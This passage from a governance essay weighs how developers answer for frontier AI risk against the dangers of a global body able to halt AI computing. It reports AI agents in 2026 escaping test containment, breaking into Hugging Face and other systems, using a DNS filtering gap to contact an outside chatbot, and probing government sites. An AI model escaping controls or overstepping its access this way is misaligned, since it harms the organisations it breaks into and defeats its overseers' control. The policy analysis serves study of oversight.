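Anthropic's main safeguard of this kind is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic choose a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. Without a stake, they should find it easier than ordinary shareholders to put safety before profit. But the trustees choose their own successors, members of the public cannot remove them, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without their consent. The trust has much the same weakness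 that Lazar finds in Facebook's Oversight Board, because its authority comes from the company that created it.

### Two pauses that OpenAI chose

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

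OpenAI responded with a partial pause. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It cited the July break-ins and the early evidence about Astra. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. The post described the two weeks in the past tense, so the public seems to have learned of the two-week pause only after it ended.

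Under a new rule in the same post, the monitoring system would page the staff responsible if it found a likely breach of a critical security boundary. They would have to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

On 20 September OpenAI was training an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, on an exercise that involved searching for information. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send a question to a chatbot outside OpenAI. An alert went off within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the automatic shutdown failed and that the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If this alert was of the most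 serious kind, OpenAI missed its own August deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools, until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how the company makes such decisions. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese news summary of it, the Safety Advisory Group reviews some decisions at each stage and the Foundation's safety committee oversees them. The public accounts attribute the September pause to the company but don't name the person or committee that ordered it.

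The evidence also came from within OpenAI, whose monitors caught the agent and whose staff investigated. OpenAI had been more open about what happened in July, when it brought in the security firm CrowdStrike as an adviser and the research groups METR and Redwood Research issued their own reports.

The public learned of OpenAI's September pause on Friday 25 September, five days after the agent got out. Reports differ on when the pause began. 日本時事新聞 dates it from 20 September, whereas KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, places the decision to halt hours after other disclosures that Friday. If the first account is right, OpenAI stopped at once but didn't tell the public for five days. If the second is right, it stopped only after several days and some bad publicity.

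Australian authorities waited longer to find out. An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a portal for the country's Medicare statistics in June, but they learned of it only in September, according to TechSpot. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another incident that the company held back while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since adopted a disclosure policy that lets any employee propose making an incident public. If staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The company leaders who advise on safeguards therefore also settle disputes about whether to tell outsiders that the safeguards failed.

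OpenAI's leadership could have rejected advice to pause, and its safety committee could have objected to how the leadership handled it, but outsiders could only criticise. The company told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", so it would decide for itself when to resume. It blocked the route the agent had used with two independent layers of protection and did further adversarial testing. It also abandoned the model involved and planned a fresh training run, so the mistake did set the company back.

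Three days before the pause ended, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. These documents are modelled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called it an "aspirational north star". A nuclear plant's operator shows its safety case to a regulator, who can refuse a licence, but no American regulator had to approve OpenAI's restart.

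Both pauses were voluntary and covered only the developer's own work. They are good evidence against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible, and no treaty organisation is likely to act within days of an alarm. Because OpenAI stopped only its own work, it needed no authority over anyone else, but the September pause also left other developers free to continue. TechSpot notes that Anthropic had admitted its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, and OpenAI's pause did nothing to address that.

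The pauses also followed break-ins that embarrassed the company and exposed its own systems. A harder test would be a danger that worries outsiders much more than it worries OpenAI, when a rival is about to overtake the company. Advocates of a halt body can reasonably say that the fourth premise of the comparative argument, that developers will go on making the choices, still held after the autumn, since it was a developer that chose to stop for eleven days.

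OpenAI's later improvements resemble Buterin's proposal. A central system called the Control Room can now stop the output of OpenAI's research models within 35 seconds of an order, whatever individual researchers' programs do. The output also stops if the Control Room fails. But OpenAI alone controls this system, while Buterin would give control to outside bodies.

### What the laws add

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is not much for companies that spend billions on computing, though a public lawsuit might hurt them more.

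Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the state penalises it for breaking that framework. The law does not specify how safe a model has to be, and a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The law therefore achieves little if the developer's commitments are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that new laws increasingly treat such frameworks as a form of external accountability, so they assessed what twelve companies' frameworks commit them to, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries.

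SB 53 probably would not have required a report to California about the events of 20 September. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that secretly sends a question to an outside chatbot probably doesn't meet that threshold. Lehane wants the law to also require developers to promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into. Under such a rule, Australia might have been notified before September.

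New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but stricter in places. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. It was due to take effect in January 2027, too late to apply in the summer and autumn of 2026.

The EU has the strongest powers of the three. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses a systemic risk must test the model, reduce the risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. From August 2026 the Commission could demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. It could also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,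 whichever is higher.

Such a sum would give even a very large company a reason to listen to Brussels. But much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. The Commission's powers also apply mainly to models that companies offer in Europe, whereas a research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the July break-in. The Commission can keep a finished model from European customers, but it cannot stop a training run in the United States.

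OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. It overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework, which does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI can therefore commit to more than the law requires, and says it sometimes does, but officials can enforce only the commitments that the law covers.

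There is even less federal law. In September 2026 Lehane was asking Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned, and he conceded that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the state bills it now supported. One of those bills would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. A developer's lobbying for rules deserves some suspicion because, as LeCun argues, rules may hurt its competitors, but Lehane wanted the federal requirements to apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable models, including OpenAI.

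### A morally binding promise

On 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's pause was still on, Trump and leading technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories included Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

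The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" and to work with an independent external auditor, who would assess whether the controls worked. Each company would also have a board committee to evaluate the reports from its internal and external auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and talked about naming someone to oversee it and about a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". According to the text, it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

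Outside audits are an improvement, because an auditor may notice what staff have missed or would rather not mention, and directors who receive a bad report in writing find it harder to claim ignorance later. But each company decides what counts as a robust control, and the auditor reports to the company's own directors. Nobody has promised to penalise those directors, although they may penalise a manager. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

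"Morally binding" is an odd phrase in an argument about the right to rule. A company has a moral reason to keep its promises, and people may fairly condemn it for breaking them, but no one has a right to enforce them on the public's behalf. Amodei, standing with the other signatories, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Developers also pledged that September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Someone who can read training logs and question engineers is much more likely to find a hidden failure than someone who only tests the finished product. Still, this access does not give evaluators the power to halt a developer's work. The benefit to the public also depends on whether evaluators can publish damaging findings without losing their access. The METR and Redwood reports on the July break-ins are an encouraging precedent.

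Some evaluators don't need developers to grant them access. Another testing group, Transluce, reported in September that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. It did so without waiting for the company to disclose anything. OpenAI had not confirmed the report, and the department found no evidence of damage.

Unlike evaluators and auditors, the FTC can compel companies to answer. It has power over unfair and deceptive business practices, and its 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic concerns possible violations of consumer protection law. This power might make the voluntary promises partly enforceable. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the FTC could treat the claim as deception. But a company that promised little and kept its promises would be much safer from such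 a charge, however dangerous its models were. The president also appoints the commissioners, and this president had just praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

The Senate has opened its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Senators can summon executives and embarrass them, but they cannot pass a law based on what they learn without the House of Representatives and, normally, the president.

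Competition law gives some people a way to punish developers for slowing down. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told staff in September about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Altman also backed Amodei's call to slow development so that safeguards could catch up, and TechSpot reports that this had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Such laws exist for a good reason, since companies that agree to hold back better products usually harm their customers. But a customer who wants faster progress may be able to sue over a joint pause, while the farmer usually can't sue anyone until a model has harmed him.

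It matters what a developer has to answer for, though defenders of developers sometimes count every lawsuit and investigation as more accountability. A company that fears an antitrust judgment more than a safety penalty is accountable, but from the farmer's point of view, partly for the wrong thing.

### The employees who asked for help

The people who build the models are best placed to notice a danger. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 of them, from over ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published an open letter to the US government called *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). More than 1,300 had signed it when Landemore and Tang wrote about it in September.

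According to Stan, the signatories asked for tools to slow AI if needed, which is closer to Buterin's emergency pause button than to Sanders's moratorium. Some headlines, such as ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), made it sound as if they wanted AI to slow at once. 凤凰网's *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that they wanted the United States to lead a multinational effort to set the pace of more advanced AI. They warned that the technology might develop faster than people could understand or control it.

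Google replied that it was committed to developing AI safely and for the benefit of society. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Altman and Demis Hassabis had themselves called for a new international body to review the most capable models and set standards for them, according to the same article.

Staff can put more pressure on a company than most outsiders can, because it cannot easily replace hundreds of experienced researchers. OpenAI's staff showed how strong the threat of leaving is in November 2023, but they used it to bring back a chief executive. Most people in well-paid jobs will not leave over a risk that may never materialise, and they may also expect someone less worried to take their place. Many staff asked a government to act, which suggests they did not think pressure inside the companies was enough.

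The letter is useful evidence for the comparative argument, because its signatories know the developers well and have a financial interest in their success. But it is mainly evidence about the danger and the weakness of the existing checks. Signing it did not authorise any particular body to stop the operator's machines in Osaka, and a thousand engineers, most of them working for a few American companies, have no more right to speak for her than their employers do.

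### Who can call a developer to account

Developers face all of the checks below, so "unaccountable" is too strong a word for them. They answer to many people, but for limited things, and seldom for a risk before it causes harm. Under these checks, someone outside the United States and the EU has a say mostly by buying from a developer, working for one or owning part of one, and none of those depends on how much danger the developer puts that person in.

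| Check on developers | People it answers to | Any say outside the US and EU? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | The Foundation's directors, with the attorneys general of California and Delaware behind them | No |
| Anthropic's trust | Its trustees, and a large enough majority of shareholders | Only as shareholders |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general and, through elections, Californians | No, though anyone can read the published frameworks |
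| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | State officials and, through elections, New Yorkers | No |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The Commission, which answers to the European Parliament | No |
| FTC investigation | Commissioners whom the president appoints | No |
| Senate investigation | Senators and the voters who elect them | No |
| Outside evaluators | The developer that lets them in, and readers of whatever they publish | Only if a developer invites an evaluator from elsewhere |
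| White House commitment | Each company's directors and, less formally, the president | Only as shareholders, who help choose some of the directors |
| Pressure from staff | The employees themselves | Only as employees |
| Loss of business | Paying customers | Yes, as customers |

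## Whether the power to halt is the greater danger

The checks on developers are weak, but they already exist. A halt body would begin with no regulator above it, no rivals and no customers who could leave, so the operator in Osaka might reasonably fear it more than she fears the developers. Whether she should depends on the worst each could do to her and how hard that would be to stop.

### The two powers at their worst

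Either side can make a serious mistake. The signers might halt AI when stopping does more harm than good, or a developer might train or release a model that it should not have.

| | Wrongful halt | Wrongful decision to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers? | Everyone who depends on industrial AI hardware, and people who would have used what it helped to invent | Perhaps everyone, including people who have never used AI |
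| How badly? | From lost income to early death, and at worst lasting rule by whoever holds the switch | From a hacked company to human extinction, or lasting rule by whoever owns the strongest model |
| Can people undo it? | Survivors can lift the halt, if those in charge let them | Often after a small accident, never after extinction |
| Who could correct it? | The signers, and any state or court with power over them | The developer, and governments with power over it, while there is still time |

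If extinction is a real possibility, the power to continue developing AI has a worse worst case than the power to halt it. For ordinary mistakes, the power to halt is more dangerous, because every wrongful halt does large damage. A developer that wrongly releases a model may cause nothing worse than a wave of fraud, but even the mildest wrongful soft pause would take away nine-tenths of the world's available computing power.

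A halt could also last far too long. Buterin thinks attempts to hold technology back cannot work forever, because whoever cheats most will get ahead. Officials who wanted to keep a halt going for decades would therefore have to extend it to smaller data centres and eventually to laptops, with more inspectors to enforce it. In *d/acc* he mentions a hypothetical extreme case in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Such control would be much harder to reverse than a year without chips, because its opponents would be under surveillance.

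Defenders of developers can add that there are several developers and only one halt body. Suppose that each of five developers has a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one goes ahead with a dangerous model is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If each also has a 10% chance of stopping over a harmless model, the chance that all five stop is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If a single body with the same error rates decided for everyone, the chance of each mistake would be 10%. Having several deciders therefore makes it much less likely that everyone stops for no reason, but more likely that someone continues when everyone should stop.

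The number of deciders also affects the risk of tyranny. A company with strong rivals cannot dictate to the world, though a race might end with a single winner. Buterin worries that where attack is easier than defence, somebody may pose as a protector and remain dominant permanently. That could be a victorious company or a halt body. Everyone who has to follow a single body is also exposed to its mistakes, and Buterin warns that central authority is often the source of the risk. One of his examples is the World Health Organization (WHO), which for years did not acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

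### The Security Council's blacklists

Nobody has ever run a global body with power to halt AI, but the UN Security Council has used emergency powers against named people, and its record is long enough to judge. In 1999 it set up a sanctions committee to freeze the assets of the Taliban, and it later extended the sanctions to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda and their associates. Governments proposed names, the committee put them on a list, and every UN member had to freeze the money of the people listed, who got no hearing.

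The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013) recounts the best-known case. On 17 October 2001, five weeks after the September 11 attacks, the committee listed Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of bin Laden. The EU copied the listing into its own law two days later, and Kadi sued in December. In 2005 the EU's General Court dismissed his case, holding that European judges could not review a measure that merely carried out the Council's orders, except against the few rules of international law that bind everybody.

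In 2008 the Court of Justice, the higher court, disagreed. It held that all EU law must respect fundamental rights, even law that carries out a UN resolution. It annulled the freeze on Kadi's money because the authorities had never told him the evidence against him, but left the freeze in place for up to three months to let them correct this. The UN committee released a summary of its reasons in October, and the European Commission listed Kadi again in November. He sued again, won in 2010, and won the final appeal in July 2013. According to *Commission v. Kadi*, a law journal note on the judgment, the judges found most of the reasons detailed enough for him to answer, but nobody had produced evidence for the allegations when he challenged them.

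By then he was off the UN list, as the Charity & Security Network reports, although American courts had rejected his constitutional claims.

The Council had changed its procedures during the case. In 2007 it opened a "focal point", an office that receives requests for removal from the list. In December 2009 it created an Ombudsperson, who collects information from governments, hears the listed person's side and reports to the committee. The committee still decides. But since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions end after 60 days unless every member of the committee agrees to keep them or one member takes the matter to the full Council. Before that, a single member could keep someone on the list by not agreeing to the removal.

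By September 2024, the committee had decided 102 cases that completed the full process and granted 71 of the requests, according to the Office of the Ombudsperson (2024). This suggests that, without the Ombudsperson, dozens of people would have stayed on the list without good reason. It doesn't give an error rate for the whole list, since people with good cases are more likely to apply, and some of those removed may once have deserved to be there. The process also depends on governments' goodwill, and seven states never replied to the Ombudsperson's requests in the two cases completed in the preceding six months. People on the UN's other sanctions lists have only the focal point, whose mandate the Council strengthened that year (United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting* (2024)).

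These reforms did not satisfy the Court of Justice, which found that, even with an Ombudsperson, UN procedures did not guarantee effective judicial protection (Opinio Juris, *The ECJ's New Appeal Judgment on Kadi*, 2013). Tzanakopoulos (2013), in *Falling Short*, had expected domestic courts to keep reviewing the sanctions until UN procedures did. *Economic Sanctions, Procedural Rights and Judicial Scrutiny* raises the objection that if European judges may override the Council, so may the judges of a country with much less respect for human rights. In a soft pause, one such court could release its own country's data centres from the halt and so defeat it for everyone.

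Buterin's chips would prevent that, but they would also remove the legal step that let Kadi win. The UN could not freeze his European bank accounts itself, so the EU had to pass a law, which a European court could annul. A soft pause would need no such law, so a judge in Osaka who ruled for the operator could not restart her machines. The founders of a halt body would have to replace that step, perhaps by giving an international court the power to order the signers to sign. The court would also have to rule quickly. Kadi waited almost four years for his first judgment, and a soft pause should be over long before then.

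### When emergency powers last

Kadi's case could be unusual. In his book *Emergency powers of international organizations between normalization and containment*, the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) compared emergency powers at the Security Council, the WHO and the EU. He calls it a ratchet when a body keeps such a power after the crisis, and a rollback when opponents force it to accept new limits. The first four cases below come from *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, his summary of the book in E-International Relations, and the last comes from a separate article, *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019).

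| Body | Emergency power | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Making laws for all states after September 11 | Ratchet: the Council did it again in 2004 and 2014 |
| Security Council | Blacklisting people without a hearing | Rollback, through the focal point and the Ombudsperson |
| WHO | Travel warnings during the SARS epidemic of 2003, which nobody had authorised it to issue | Ratchet: member states wrote emergency powers into its rules in 2005 |
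| WHO | Emergency measures against swine flu from 2009 | Rollback, after accusations that it had overreacted |
| EU | Strict conditions on loans to Greece and other states from 2010 | Mostly a ratchet by 2019 |

The United States and most other permanent members of the Security Council wanted to keep both of the Council's powers, so the wishes of the strongest states cannot explain why one lasted and the other did not. Kreuder-Sonnen's explanation is that the two sides argue over whether a power is proportionate, and events make one side's arguments more believable. Supporters have to convince people that the threat makes the power necessary and that the power works, while opponents have to convince them that it does too much harm.

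In 2004, when the Council ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, fear of terrorism was still high and the order restricted only governments. Its supporters could dismiss objections based on the UN Charter as "legal niceties". The dispute over the blacklists was most intense between 2006 and 2012, when the fear had faded and opponents could point to individuals who had lost basic rights. The two WHO cases also fit this pattern, since SARS ended within months and looked like a success, while swine flu turned out to be fairly mild.

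Kreuder-Sonnen thinks those who want to make a power permanent usually start with an advantage. They often have secret information about the threat, and revoking the power may need the agreement of the states that gain from it. Judges also hesitate to strike down measures in a crisis. In 2012, during the euro crisis, the court that had ruled for Kadi upheld the fund behind the EU's emergency loans. But Kreuder-Sonnen calls permanence a tendency, and the table shows that opponents sometimes win.

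On this theory, a soft pause would probably not last for decades. Its costs would be enormous and visible, and if it worked there would be no catastrophe to point to, so after a year the danger might seem exaggerated, as it did with swine flu. Most likely, the pause would end but the power to impose one would remain. Buterin counts it as an advantage that merely having this power would do developers little harm, but for the same reason few people would campaign to abolish it.

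An emergency power can be dangerous even when nobody is using it. In *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, a collection of short essays by Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues (2021), Monika Heupel describes the Council's lawmaking as a reservoir of emergency power that it could draw on again. She explains that the Council made this power seem normal by working with established organisations, copying their reporting forms, offering critics a role, and not punishing states that ignored the rules. A halt body could similarly win over AI researchers by hiring them as inspectors. *WHO decides on the exception?*, by Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, describes an "emergency trap", in which having emergency powers makes it easier to treat the next problem as an emergency. Signers who had used the switch against a runaway AI might be tempted to use it again over a wave of cybercrime.

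We should not read too much into a handful of cases. Vabulas (2020), reviewing the book in *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, suggests that some ratchets may simply be reforms of inadequate rules. Vabulas also suspects that the consent of powerful states matters more than argument. The book studies bodies that used emergency powers and leaves out crises in which a body should have acted but didn't. Heupel adds that the Council had made laws of this kind on only three subjects by 2021, so states seem to have accepted the power within limits.

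All these organisations relied on states to carry out their decisions. Locked chips would enforce a halt without states' help, so the cases understate the danger of a halt body. But they also overstate it in one respect, because most of the organisations' powers were improvised in a crisis, while a halt body could have written limits from the start. The WHO after 2005 is the closest test of rules written in advance. Critics accused it of doing too much about swine flu, and five years later it did too little about Ebola.

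### Limits on the switch itself

The most direct way to make the power to halt AI less dangerous is to limit it. Under Buterin's rule, the codes unlock every machine or none, so the signers could not blacklist one country or spare a company that had bribed them. He suggests that the chips could even require proof that the signers had published their codes on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter, so that nobody could run machines on a private code. Buterin contrasts this equal treatment with the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to race ahead and then in effect force China to accept a limit on its machines.

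The rule lets the signers choose when to halt AI, and a halt hurts whoever is about to catch up, so they could time it to favour the leading country. A halt would also weigh less on a country with many older, unlocked machines, or with factories that secretly left out the lock, though Buterin would use random inspections to catch that kind of cheating. Because the signers could not make exceptions, they could not spare hospitals. Kreuder-Sonnen's cases suggest that a universal halt would also be harder to resist, since nobody could complain, as Kadi did, of being singled out. The blacklists met effective resistance partly because they targeted particular people, while the laws that bound every state alike survived.

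Buterin expects the inconvenience of going online each week for a code to keep the scheme from spreading to consumer devices. That protection seems weak, because most phones and laptops are already online every day.

Several independent keyholders protect against one who is corrupt or mistaken, but how well depends on how many must agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three signers has a 2% chance of wrongly refusing to sign in a quiet year and a 30% chance of wrongly continuing to sign in an emergency. Suppose also that refusals in the same year would overlap. The results below assume that the signers' mistakes are independent.

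| Signatures a machine needs | Chance of a wrongful halt | Chance of missing a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| All three (Buterin's rule) | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Any two | 0.12% | 21.6% |
| Any one | 0.0008% | 65.7% |

Of the three rules, Buterin's is by far the most likely to catch an emergency, but also by far the most likely to cause a wrongful halt, because any one signer can stop everything. It also makes a halt hard to end, since all three signers must agree to resume. A government that controlled one signer could keep the whole world's machines stopped until its demands were met, much as one member of the sanctions committee could once keep a person on the list. The signers' mistakes would probably not be independent either, and if all three relied on the same laboratory's report, they might be little better than a single signer.

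Automatic expiry can prevent an endless halt only if the halt is what expires. In Buterin's scheme, the permission to compute expires each week, so a halt continues if the signers quarrel, lose their keys or do nothing. To make the halt expire, the founders would have to reverse the default, as the Security Council did in 2011 for people whose removal the Ombudsperson recommends. A chip could unlock itself after a year without codes, but then an owner could store chips for a year and use them free of any control.

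A better version might lower the number of signatures needed to run the machines as a halt goes on. With nine keyholders, running the machines could normally require seven signatures, so three refusals would start a halt. After six months five signatures might be enough, and after a year three, so continuing the halt would then take seven refusals. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed something similar for national emergencies, with each extension requiring a larger majority. Keyholders could still evade the rule by letting the machines run for a week and then starting a new halt, unless the rules required a long gap between halts.

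A global body's power to halt AI should also expire unless renewed, while the safeguard against that power should continue without renewal. Under UN sanctions, the safeguard is the part that expires. Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734* notes that the Ombudsperson's mandate runs only until June 2027. The freeze on a listed person's money has no such end date.

No chip can distinguish a real warning sign from a false one, so some limits have to be legal. Kreuder-Sonnen (2023), in *Does Europe Need an Emergency Constitution?*, proposes that rules made in advance should specify who declares an emergency, who then uses the emergency powers, and how far those powers go. International organisations have hardly any such rules. Markus Patberg, writing in the same collection as Heupel, doubts that they would be effective, because judges ruling during a crisis fear obstructing the response and may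 lack the information to object. That is a good reason to build limits into the hardware where possible, since a chip that counts signatures works the same way in a crisis as at any other time.

### Whether a smaller power needs to meet a lower bar

We let firefighters break down a stranger's door without asking, partly because of the fire and partly because their powers are limited. They cannot search the owner's desk, and they leave when the fire is out. If they could stay as long as they liked and decide for themselves what counted as a fire, a worse fire would not make us happier about letting them in.

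The faults of developers, which some advocates rely on, are a reason to want some power to stop dangerous projects, but they do not reduce what that power could do to the operator in Osaka, who has done nothing wrong. If those faults alone lowered the bar, the halt body would need to meet fewer conditions the more reckless the developers were, and its staff would gain by exaggerating the danger. Limits on the power, by contrast, directly address the operator's reason for demanding a high bar.

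Scherz's view that more powerful institutions must meet a higher standard seems to support this only partly. The limits above take away much of the signers' freedom to choose whom to stop and for how long, but they do not change the direct effect and high impact that put the soft pause at her highest level. A tightly limited body might therefore stay at that level, although she says the link between power and standards is not a strict correlation. Pettit's account of freedom gives more support, because his objection is to uncontrolled power and each of these limits is a form of control. That support is much weaker if the signers can rewrite the limits themselves.

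Expiry may be the most important limit. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that proportionality, which weighs a measure against the harm it prevents, can justify only truly exceptional measures, and that permanent authority needs some form of democratic legitimacy. On this view, an emergency could justify a halt that really ends, but not a power to halt that remains in place for decades, even if each use of it was short. So the limits could make a particular halt easier to justify, but whoever creates and controls the power would still need authorisation from the people it affects.

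The danger from developers is relevant again here because it helps determine whether a halt is justified at all. Without that danger, even a short halt would be disproportionate. The limits on the power to halt help determine how far we need to trust the people who order one.

A critic can reply that these limits would ruin the body. Signers whose only option is to stop everything will hesitate to act, perhaps until it is too late. If more of them have to agree, they will fail to act in more emergencies. And a developer that knows when the halt must end can spend the year improving its methods and buying chips, then start its dangerous training run on the day the codes return. Buterin can answer that the year is for building defences, and that cutting computing power by 90 to 99 percent could decide whether humans win a fast struggle against a runaway AI. Nobody knows whether a year is long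 enough to prepare, but if it is, that would justify a short halt.

Whether tight limits on the halt body are worthwhile depends on how much they weaken it. Under the invented figures used earlier to compare institutions, the halt body's expected harm is 40*p* + 3, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe if developers decide alone. The expected harm under national rules with shared inspections is 50*p* + 0.9. Suppose tight limits cut the harm from the halt body's abuse and delay from 3 to 1, but also weaken it so that it leaves 55% of the danger instead of 40%. Its expected harm is then 55*p* + 1, which is worse than the national rules at every value of *p*. If it leaves only 45% of the danger, its expected harm is 45*p* + 1, which is better than the national rules when *p* is above 2% and better than the unlimited halt body when *p* is below 40%.

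The case for a limited body therefore depends on how much protection its limits give up. Advocates who claim the safety of a body whose power expires after a year cannot also claim the protection of one that can halt AI for as long as necessary.
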